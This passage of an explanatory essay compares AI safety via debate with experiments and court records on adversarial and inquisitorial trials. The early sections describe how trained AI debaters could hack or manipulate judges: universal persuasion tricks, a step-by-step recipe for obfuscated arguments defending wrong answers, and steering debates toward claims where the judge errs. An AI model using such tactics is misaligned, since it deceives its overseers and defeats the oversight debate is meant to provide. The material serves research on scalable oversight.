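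If only one side searches, the result depends on which side that is. In a proposer–critic debate, the critic always argues against the proposer's answer, so a search by the critic alone helps the truth only when that answer is wrong. With n = 16 and equal spreads, the judge accepts 13% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, judge accuracy falls from 64% to about 56%. The proposer still gets more reward for correct answers than for wrong ones, so training on these verdicts could improve its accuracy. A judge who knew about the search could also correct for it, as the informed courts in the economic models do. Subtracting 1.77 from the critic's score would make the judge right 67% of the time, slightly more often than if nobody searched.

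### Why best-of-n only approximates training

Because best-of-n only selects among arguments the model already writes, a trick the model would use once in a million attempts appears at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16. In reinforcement learning, if the trick appears once and earns a high reward, the update makes the model more likely to use it again. Its frequency needs to double only about 20 times for the trick to become common.

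A trained model can also carry a trick from one question to the next, whereas best-of-n starts from scratch each time. Gould and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since training may select for "universal" ways of hacking the judge that work on any question. A debater may learn such tricks because, as Kenton and colleagues note in a summary of their 2026 training experiments, convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play in which a model learns from its own verdicts, without reference answers. Such training assumes that the model's verdicts track correctness. Zhou found that this assumption fails, so answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

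Best-of-n may still predict the direction training will take. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does for the same gain. But when they plotted the true score against the score being optimized, the two methods gave similar curves, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Gould and colleagues therefore pay more attention to the slope of such a curve than to its peak, and they note that the similarity may not carry over neatly to a two-player game.

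The paper's own version of best-of-n imitates training both the proposer and the critic. For each question, the debating model generates 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The critic favors the critiques that most reduce the judge's belief in an answer, and the proposer then favors the answers that hold up best against them. In the limit, the proposer would pick the answer whose worst critique does the least damage. This takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question and costs about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't practical for long debates.

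### Flaws that neither debater can find

In a real debate, an argument's score depends partly on whether the opponent can answer it. The two-sided model leaves this out by treating the score as a property of the argument alone. In the prime-counting game, Bob exposed Alice's false total by naming the half of the range where her count was wrong, which works only if he can tell which half that is. In experiments with human debaters and judges, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

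Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof behind the fast test must contain an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

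A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. But Barnes and Christiano were able to construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Their method is roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. It should be substantial enough to support your answer if it is false and you assume it anyway.
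3. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Do the same for the new claim, and repeat.

After ten such steps in defense of a wrong answer, the chance that every claim is true is about one in a thousand. The dishonest debater usually has about five false claims to reason from and doesn't need to know which ones they are.

Building such an argument takes much less work than refuting it, so a debater trained to win has reason to learn the tactic. Making both debaters equally more capable doesn't necessarily help the honest one. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments often look like that too. In one of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest disagreement about a basic claim was over whether it was nearly certain or only 96% likely. They thought the judge would often have to be at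 least 99% sure of such claims to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to expect.

They concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find any flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Debate could still help a judge with arguments too long to read, but perhaps not with ones that are long compared with the computation used in training.

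### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks it into smaller claims that would settle it. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then says whether Bob's previous estimate was too high, too low or about right, and picks one of the smaller claims to break down further. She gains if Bob's new estimates imply that the previous one was off in the direction she named, and loses if they imply it was off in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

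Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime and Bob says it isn't. The number is the product of two primes, exactly one of which lies below its square root. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can reply that exactly one does, without saying which, and give each range a 10% chance. The range Alice picks next probably contains no factor, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, his next estimate will be off by about one point. To win a substantial reward, Alice would have to know where the factor is.

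Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her from benefiting from obfuscation, on average over questions. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not vastly more. They also prove that, under two conditions, an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful.

The first is that Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that comes up. This excludes knowledge that she can't break down into steps, such as intuition from seeing thousands of similar cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, accepts this as a limitation of the protocol.

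The second condition is stability. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof whose steps must all hold, ρ equals the number of steps. The protocol saves work compared with writing out the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each level.

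This is a real restriction, because Barnes and Christiano's difficult cases were long chains in which every step matters. If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They add that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments anyway.

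The guarantee can also require a lot of computation and ensure only a small reward. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward from a single final round can be as high as 1. These are worst-case bounds, and real debates might do much better, but a reward that small would be hard to detect during training.

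The theory has also needed correction because the main theorem in its first version defined stability incorrectly. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they co-authored the July 2026 revision.

### Mistakes the judge makes consistently

Even a perfect protocol of this kind relies on the judge to settle the last, simplest claim. The proofs model human judgment as an oracle, a device that answers any question, and count its answers as the truth. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later paper on debate protocols, models human judgment the same way and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. If the judge is wrong about the last claim, the protocol will reproduce the error.

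How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that random errors should average out over training. If a judge reverses a tenth of its verdicts at random, a debater who deserves to win every time still wins 90% of the time. The reward is noisier, but it still favors the same behavior. Developers can also reduce random errors by collecting several verdicts and taking the majority. If each of nine independent verdicts has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000.

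This seems to conflict with the model by Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, in which a court's random mistakes encouraged both sides to exaggerate. But advocates in that model received a larger award for a more extreme claim, which gave them a reason to give up credibility that a debater who can only win or lose doesn't have.

Consistent errors don't average out, because the judge makes the same mistake at every vote. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), whose work Carro and colleagues summarize, show that such errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, where each round examines a smaller part of the argument. The danger is greater than the judge's average accuracy suggests, because the debaters influence which claim the judge finally sees. For example, a judge tested on randomly chosen simple claims might be right about 99% of them but always err in the dishonest debater's favor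 on the other 1%. If the debater could steer the debate to any of 100 such claims, there would be a 63% chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong.

Voudouris and co-authors suggest that juries could help if their members make different mistakes. If the jurors are all copies of one model, they share the same blind spots, and Carro and colleagues found in tests of judge panels that a majority vote then preserves their shared errors.

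The safety case therefore depends on developers showing that the people whose judgments they use have only limited consistent error, and that an AI imitating those people adds little error of its own. How low the error must be is an open question. The evidence so far suggests that judges make predictable mistakes. Elasky and colleagues examined 20 combinations of models, tasks and protocols. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting a wrong answer, which gives an advantage to a proposer who defends wrong answers.

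Human judges have predictable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader, while the facts of the story stayed the same. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show an effect for any one tactic.

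Liu and colleagues used a light form of search to select the manipulated debates, keeping a debate only if the tactic changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges toward the side using it and changed no verdict the other way. These arguments also swayed human judges, even though nobody had optimized them against humans.

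## Laboratory tests of party-led and judge-led fact-finding

The results of the economic models depend heavily on whether the judge understands that advocates select their evidence. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have run simulated trials to see how people behave as judges, lawyers and witnesses. Few of these experiments show which procedure produces more correct verdicts, because in most of them the case had no right answer or nobody gave a verdict.

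### Two presenters and a biased judge

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller valued adversarial procedure because it counters the tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar." A judge who leads the inquiry has to form a theory of the case early and may then be more receptive to evidence that fits it. *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) tested Fuller's claim on college students. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, by the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska, describes the experiment in detail and criticizes it thoroughly.

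The students had to decide whether a man had acted in lawful self-defense when he used force against somebody who assaulted him in a tavern. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the act was lawful and 25 suggesting that it wasn't. Half of the students first heard about a series of cases in which similar acts were mostly unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. In the adversarial version, one person at a table marked "defense" read out the favorable statements, and another at a table marked "prosecution" read out the rest. In the other version, one person read out all 50, still in two blocks.

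The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of students without the induced bias. Biased students convicted more often when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating block.

In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, competition also corrects a jury's initial leaning, but it does so because the side the jury favors produces less evidence. In this experiment, each side's evidence was fixed at 25 statements, so the correction must have come from how the students listened. In *Book Review*, their 1977 assessment of this research, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what an obvious partisan tells them but are less critical of a single presenter who seems balanced. If so, part of the danger of hearing one presenter is that the judge trusts that person too much.

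Damaska accepts the result but denies that the experiment compared adversarial with inquisitorial procedure. An inquisitorial judge questions the witnesses, but these students only listened in both versions. They also did not have to decide whether any statement was true, so their task was closer to hearing closing arguments than to hearing evidence. Continental European courts also let the two sides argue against each other at that stage. The experimenters recognized that their nonadversarial judge was passive, but believed that the simulation still went a considerable way toward the pure model.

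The case also had no correct verdict. Damaska points out that the students who followed their bias may have been right. The "bias" was information that similar acts were usually unlawful, and a sensible judge might well let that decide a case in which the other evidence was split 25 to 25. When the evidence is that balanced, even a slight influence can change the verdict. Damaska suspects that the difference between the two versions might have vanished if the students had been told to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt.

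Damaska proposed a better test. An experimenter would film a staged crime, list every fact the film shows, and have witnesses watch it and testify. In some trials, the judge would question the witnesses directly, perhaps with a file summarizing what each had seen. In others, the judge would listen silently while lawyers examined and cross-examined them. Each judge would write down what had happened, and the experimenter would compare this with the film. Half of the judges would start with a bias, so the test would also show whether judges who have to ask the questions are more likely to find what they expected.

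### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the lawyers instead of the judge in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a similar fight, in which Zemp knocked down his friend Adams, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass. The students had five chances to buy facts with points they would otherwise keep, and each fact required more points than the last. Then they chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

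Half of the students worked for a client and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The others worked for the court and were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible." Each student also learned whether the opposing lawyer worked for a client or for the court. The experimenters set the share of favorable facts that each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%. Students working for the court had no client, so for them a fact counted as favorable if it hurt the opposing lawyer's client or, when neither lawyer had a client, if it helped an arbitrarily chosen party.

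| Share of facts that were favorable | Average facts bought by lawyers with a client | Average facts bought by lawyers working for the court |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Having a client to defend made students search harder only when they were losing. In Lind and colleagues' explanation, a lawyer working for the court can stop once they are confident about the case, while a lawyer with a client stops after finding enough favorable evidence to win.

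Lawyers with a client passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while lawyers working for the court passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues paired the students after the experiment to work out what a judge would receive. Two lawyers working for the court gave the judge an accurate picture of what they had found. When only one side had a partisan lawyer, the mix shifted toward that side by about 10 percentage points, for example from 50–50 to 60–40. Two partisan lawyers cancelled each other out when the facts were evenly divided, but when the facts divided 25–75, the judge received a mix of about 36–64.

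The difference in search effort can account for almost all of this last shift. In the partisan pairs, the student with the weaker case bought an average of 27.5 facts and the one with the stronger case bought 17. If each passed on only the favorable facts, the judge would see about 7 for the weaker case (25% of 27.5) and about 13 for the stronger (75% of 17), a 35–65 mix. If both had bought the same number, the mix would have been 25–75. In the coin version of Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the jury sees the right proportions because both sides flip the coin equally often. Here the students with the weaker case searched about 60% more than their opponents, so a jury that took the evidence at face value would have underestimated the stronger case.

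Lind and colleagues see a benefit in extra work by the side that seems to be losing, because it compensates when the first facts that lawyers find are unrepresentative. But they note that if those facts are representative, the judge never sees the full strength of the better case. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because there was no underlying truth for the facts to represent. Rivalry didn't give the judge more facts either. The pairs presented about 18 to 20 different facts in every arrangement, with no reliable differences.

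Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would search this way. Each student had only one case, but a busy public defender has many and may respond to a bad start by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time saved on a case that looks winnable. Giving each student several cases at once would test this.

Students with a client were slightly more candid when they expected a partisan opponent. On a scale where 0 means passing on the same mix of favorable and unfavorable facts they had found and 1 means hiding everything unfavorable, they averaged about 0.85 against a partisan and 0.95 against a lawyer working for the court. Lind and colleagues suspect that the rivalry made the students misread some unfavorable facts as favorable. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that the candor was tactical, because a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to reveal it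 first, as defense lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, the threat of exposure made partisans a little more honest, which is the effect Irving and colleagues hope for in debate.

### Spending to win

An experiment in Lausanne represented advocates' effort as spending on a trial. The 234 students played in pairs, one as a doctor and the other as a patient. The doctor chose whether to pay for extra care, which reduced the chance of an injury costing the patient 100 units. After an injury, both sides secretly chose how much to spend on the trial. The judge then added a head start to the spending of whichever side was in the right, which was the doctor if the doctor had paid for extra care, and the patient otherwise. The head start was 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version, and the side with the higher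 total won.

If h is the head start as a share of the damages and both sides play the equilibrium strategies, the side in the right wins with probability

h + (1 − h)²/2.

This is 52% for the adversarial version and 74.5% for the inquisitorial one. With no head start, it is 50%, because two equally determined parties who can buy victory give the judge no information about who deserves to win.

The students spent more than the theory predicts. When they could not settle out of court, they spent an average of 53 units each in the adversarial version and 41 in the inquisitorial one, against predictions of 40 and 15. When they could settle, they did so in 51% of adversarial cases and 43.5% of inquisitorial ones, and those who failed to settle spent even more at trial. Without the option to settle, doctors took care in 56% of inquisitorial cases and 45% of adversarial ones, but this difference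 was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for what care cost each doctor. When settlement was possible, the difference was smaller and not significant.

The correct side won more often in the inquisitorial version. But the experimenters built in this advantage by assuming that the judge's contribution always favors the correct side. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a judge who already leans toward the truth, and doesn't test whether a judge who investigates will find it.

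The results also complicate the finding that the losing side tries harder. Careless doctors spent about 26 units more than careful ones, but patients with weak cases spent about 13 units less than patients with strong ones. The theory had predicted that patients with weak cases would spend more, and partly because they didn't, adversarial verdicts were more accurate than predicted. A weak case apparently makes some people fight harder and others give up, as Diamond and Zeisel suspected.

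### When one side is hiding the decisive fact

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) used cases that had a right answer. One party, "Mr. Right," deserved to win, and the other, "Mr. Wrong," knew something that would discredit his own case. In the adversarial trials, the two parties controlled which facts came out, and the judge, called the referee, stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial trials, the referee controlled the fact-finding as well as the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome.

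The experimenters also varied what Mr. Right knew about the discrediting fact. Only Mr. Wrong knew anything about it in the private-information condition, while Mr. Right had a clue to its content in the correlated-information condition.

In an invented example, a buyer claims that a van's engine was already failing when the seller sold it, and the seller denies having known of any problem. In fact, a garage had warned the seller a week before the sale that the engine wouldn't last. Under private information, the buyer doesn't know that anybody inspected the van and could only ask the right question by chance. Under correlated information, the buyer has found a garage's appointment card in the glove compartment. The buyer still doesn't know what the mechanic said, but knows to ask about the visit and has good reason to keep asking if the seller is evasive.

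When information was private, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the hidden fact more effectively and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when information was correlated.

A plausible explanation is that a different person asks the questions in each procedure. When the buyer has no clue, having the buyer ask them gains nothing, and a referee who can question both parties and follow up on anything odd may well do better. But a buyer with a clue knows where to look, and in an inquisitorial trial that knowledge helps only if the referee thinks to ask for it or the buyer manages to volunteer it.

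In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an opponent corrects a naive judge by proving a fact that the opponent already knows. The correlated condition suggests that an opponent who has only a clue can sometimes get the other side to reveal the fact. In the private condition, even an opponent who was right and wanted to win did worse than a neutral questioner. Debates in which both debaters read the same text favor the opponent more than either condition does. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe favor the opponent less than either, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, so questioning can't reveal it.

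Block and Parker used the same data to study what referees did when the hidden fact never emerged. Shin's model gives the adversarial judge an advantage in these cases, but that advantage depends on an inference from silence that the referees didn't draw, and the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because the procedures bring out different facts and so may leave different kinds of cases unresolved. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will make the right inference when both advocates are silent.

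Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money at stake equally. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which predicts that using advocates leads to moderate decisions. Suppose $100 belongs entirely to one of the parties. A referee who always splits it equally is off by $50 every time. One who gives it all to the likelier party and is right 70% of the time is off by $30 on average. Splitting avoids ever being off by the full $100, but it ignores whatever the referee has learned. Debate judges who must name a winner can't split the stake, but those who report a probability can do much the same by staying near 50%.

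### Competing experts and harder problems

In Block and co-authors' cases, one party withheld a fact that anybody would understand once it came out. Experiments on competing expert witnesses come closer to a reasoning gap, because the decision maker's problem is itself partly what makes the task difficult. In one of them, competition between two experts made the experts more truthful and improved their listeners' decisions.

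Another experiment tested who benefits from competing testimony. On its own, it did not bring unsophisticated subjects up to the level of sophisticated ones, or make decisions on difficult problems as good as decisions on easy ones. The unsophisticated subjects caught up when the experimenters added penalties for lying, or a threat that somebody would verify the experts' statements. Letting the experts exchange reasons for their statements had a similar effect. These additions did less to close the gap between difficult and easy problems.

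This supports part of the case for debate, because the exchange of reasons helped the weaker judges, while the mere presence of two opposed experts did not. But bringing weak judges up to the level of strong ones may still leave both struggling with hard questions. Neither experiment made the experts better at arguing, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit would survive if both experts became more persuasive.

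### Testimony that leans toward one side

In the search experiment, lawyers received fixed facts, which they could only show or hide. Real evidence often comes from people, and a lawyer's work can change what they say. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this in two studies with psychology undergraduates as witnesses and lawyers. The witnesses, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, watched a film of a fight. A different student lawyer then interviewed each witness, in either an adversarial or a nonadversarial role. A week after watching the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

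In both studies, witnesses interviewed by an adversarial lawyer tended to slant their testimony toward that lawyer's client. The slant changed what listeners who didn't know how the testimony had come about believed about the facts and about who was responsible. Damaska had described how this could happen. A witness preparing with a lawyer senses what the lawyer hopes to hear and fills gaps in memory to match, and by the time of the trial the additions may feel like real memories. If so, the witness isn't lying, and a judge won't find signs of dishonesty.

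Sheppard and Vidmar found that the lawyer's Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people that showed up as aggressiveness in the interview, was an important factor in the testimony. Adversarial lawyers who scored low on it frequently got testimony that hurt their own clients. This is probably the closest the classic experiments come to varying an advocate's skill, and the more manipulative advocates got more favorable testimony regardless of what had happened in the fight. But the students who acted as lawyers already differed in Machiavellianism before the experiment, so other differences between them may have contributed.

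*Adversary Social Roles* (Vidmar and Laird, 1983) reports that students who had witnessed a dispute leaned in their testimony toward whichever side had called them, even though no lawyer had interviewed or coached them. According to *Which is better* (Thomas, 2023), the Australian judge Ray Finkelstein has suggested that courts should be able to appoint an independent examiner to question witnesses before trial. This would remove the influence that Sheppard and Vidmar measured, but the court would also have to call the witnesses itself to remove the one that Vidmar and Laird found.

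### Retained and blinded experts

Professional expertise does not seem to protect witnesses from this kind of drift. Otto's *Bias and expert testimony of mental health professionals in adversarial proceedings* reports a preliminary simulation that found some support for the suspicion that these professionals' testimony varies with the side that hires them.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie et al., 2013) reports a stronger test. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files using two standard instruments for estimating the risk of reoffending. They led some experts to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defense. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that the average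 prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defense experts. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the gap can't be due to lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them. Real litigants can also choose experts that way, which would widen the gap.

If the two sides' experts are equally biased in opposite directions, a court can average their scores and lose little accuracy, as with the exaggerations in Emons and Fluet's model. If only one side can afford an expert, there is no opposing bias to offset that expert's.

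Blinding experts is a remedy that leaves the adversarial trial mostly intact. An intermediary chooses the expert and passes on the file without revealing which side has asked for an opinion. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. Each side had an expert, and in some versions one of the two was blinded. Without a blinded expert, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a favorable verdict for whichever side had one, which would move the 46% to about 63% if it was the plaintiff and 30% if it was the doctor.

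This experiment measured persuasiveness, and jurors gave the blinded expert extra trust whichever side the expert supported. Robertson and Yokum wrote the case to include negligent care, so a blinded expert for the doctor moved jurors away from the better verdict. In practice, blinded experts would presumably side more often with the party in the right, which would justify some extra trust. Robertson and Yokum had to assume this, because the script determined what each expert said.

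Blinding also fails if a party can keep asking until it gets the opinion it wants. Suppose an unbiased expert has a 20% chance of mistakenly siding with the party that is wrong. If that party can commission five independent opinions and show the court only one, it has a 67% chance of finding a favorable one. This selection biases what the jury sees even though each expert is neutral. It is best-of-n again, and the court can allow for it only if it knows how many opinions the party commissioned. Courts could avoid the problem by controlling the appointment of experts, another reform that Finkelstein recommends.

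### Accuracy and perceived fairness

Of these experiments, Block and co-authors' trials most directly compare how well decisions matched the facts under party-led and judge-led questioning. The work on competing experts also scores decisions against right answers, but it compares kinds of testimony, not kinds of judge. The Lausanne experiment measures how often the side in the right wins, with the judge's help built into the design. The other experiments measure factors that may affect accuracy, such as search effort, slanted testimony or the influence of a blinded expert.

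Advocates of the adversarial system also often cite a separate group of experiments that measure only whether people find a procedure fair. Diamond and Zeisel review several from a 1975 book by Thibaut and Walker. In one, students took part in a simulated case about business espionage. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and some didn't know. Both participants and observers preferred the adversarial trial.

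Thibaut and Walker then looked for what made the adversarial procedure attractive. Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on the client's side instead of the court's, and when the client chose the lawyer. Each raised their satisfaction by the same amount. Observers' satisfaction depended only on whether there were two lawyers. In another experiment, people preferred this procedure even when they didn't yet know which side they would be on.

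Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all shared this preference for adversarial procedures. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) likewise concludes that experimental subjects invariably prefer them, whichever system they are used to at home. Familiarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, but people may value having their own advocate for reasons unrelated to the truth. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) asked about truth and justice separately and found that people associated inquisitorial procedure more with truth and adversarial procedure more with justice. These are beliefs about accuracy that nobody checked against actual verdicts.

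### Simplified inquisitors and unmeasured skill

Many of the subjects were students, and Diamond and Zeisel ask whether a broader group of adults would behave the same way. College students may be less willing than other people to hand control to a judge, which would exaggerate the preference for adversarial trials. But Sheppard and Vidmar argue that their results are conservative because their lawyers were untrained, and real lawyers should be better at shaping testimony. They also caution that real courts may have safeguards against slanted testimony that a simulation lacks. Murrie and co-authors found partisan drift among practicing professionals, so that effect, at least, doesn't depend on student subjects.

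Diamond and Zeisel are mainly concerned that the experiments exaggerate the contrast between the two systems. European trials also have lawyers on opposing sides, who suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. Some American judges take firm control of their courtrooms. They consider it a parody to have an experimental inquisitor who receives information only by asking questions and stops whenever they have heard enough. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the best procedure may lie between the extremes the experiments compare.

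Simplified experiments can also make judge-led fact-finding look better than it is in practice. Thomas cites research by Jacqueline Hodgson on France, where prosecutors with judicial status supervise most investigations. Hodgson found that these prosecutors stayed in their offices, oversaw dozens of cases at once and mostly reviewed files after the police had done their work. They also tolerated aggressive questioning aimed at confessions. This fieldwork is more than twenty years old and covers one country, but it shows that a neutral official with the power to investigate may do little investigation.

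Lind and colleagues acknowledge that they tested pure types of procedure, and say that their results apply to a real legal system only as far as it resembles one of them. This makes the experiments hard to use for choosing between the French and English systems. The limitation matters less for questions such as how the evidence changes when both lawyers are partisan, because the experiment was designed to isolate that effect.

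The most important omission for the study of debate is the advocate's skill. Thomas, an English barrister, notes that cross-examination depends heavily on it, since a barrister who has questioned hundreds of witnesses will usually do better than a beginner. Similarly, an expert who testifies every month will do better than a nervous first-time witness. A witness's performance under cross-examination is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the testimony is true.

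Which procedure is better may depend on how evenly the parties are matched. Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025) model this in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*. In their model, adversarial procedure leads to better outcomes when the parties are evenly matched. Inquisitorial procedure does better once one side has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, because the judge can limit the bias in what the stronger side presents. None of the experiments described here tested this, which would require giving one side a strong advocate and the other a weak one, then counting correct verdicts under both procedures.

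## Court records on how much the lawyer changes the verdict

Courts give some defendants much better lawyers than others, which provides the variation in skill that the missing experiment needs. The experiment also needs a count of correct verdicts, which courts can't provide because nobody knows for certain who was guilty. Court records can still show how often a different lawyer would have changed the outcome, which sets a minimum on how often courts get cases wrong.

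### Why ordinary comparisons mislead

Comparing lawyers' win rates isn't enough to show how much a lawyer changes the verdict, because clients and lawyers choose each other. Suppose lawyer A wins 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, while lawyer B wins 90% and 30%. If A takes 90 strong cases and 10 weak ones, and B takes 10 strong and 90 weak, A wins 74 cases and B wins only 36, even though B is better at both kinds. Researchers can adjust for the charge and the client's criminal record, but a lawyer who turned a case down may have noticed something that isn't in the court records, such as an alibi that sounded invented.

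Random assignment removes this problem. If a court assigns cases by rotation, every lawyer gets the same mix on average, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the lawyers. In the United States, random assignment happens only with defendants who can't afford to hire a lawyer. The court gives them either a public defender, who is on salary at a defense office, or an appointed lawyer, who is in private practice and is paid by the government for the case. Even for these defendants, random assignment is rare. For *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) contacted more than fifty public defender offices and found that the overwhelming majority did not use it.

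### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Starting in April 1993, a clerk in Philadelphia logged murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer and assigned every fifth one to the public defender's office. The rest got appointed lawyers. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) used this rule to compare 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

Assignments sometimes changed because defendants hired private lawyers, or because the public defender's office had to give up cases in which it had a conflict of interest and took others in their place. Of the defendants assigned to the office, 59.2% still had a public defender at their formal arraignment, compared with 15.5% of those assigned to appointed lawyers. The rotation therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44% of defendants. If the rotation affected results only through the type of lawyer, dividing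 the gap in results between the two assigned groups by 0.44 gives the effect of having a public defender, which economists call an instrumental variables estimate. Anderson and Heaton's preferred version also adjusts for factors including the defendant's age, record and charges.

| | Assigned to an appointed lawyer | Assigned to a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
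| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16.1 points |
| Guilty plea | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21.3 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |

Public defenders cut murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and time in prison by 24%, relative to the averages in the first column.

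The result for murder convictions is much less certain than the one for life sentences. The two assigned groups differ by only 2.2 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. Dividing by 0.44 gives about 5 points, and the statistical adjustments raise that to 11. The estimate is also no longer significant once Anderson and Heaton correct for testing several outcomes. The effect on life sentences is about 15 points even without the adjustments, and it remains significant after the correction.

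Anderson and Heaton also used the method most earlier researchers had used, comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusting for what the records showed. This way, they found no effect on murder convictions and a drop of only 5 points in life sentences. In this case, the usual method would have made the lawyer look much less important than random assignment suggests.

### Lawyers in the same case and the same office

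Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compares people whom San Francisco police arrested over the same event. The public defender's office avoids representing two defendants in one case, because what helps one may hurt the other. A public defender has about an hour before the hearing to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and choose one, and the others get appointed lawyers. The choice was unrelated to the defendants' race, age, criminal history or the severity of their charges, although it was not made by lottery.

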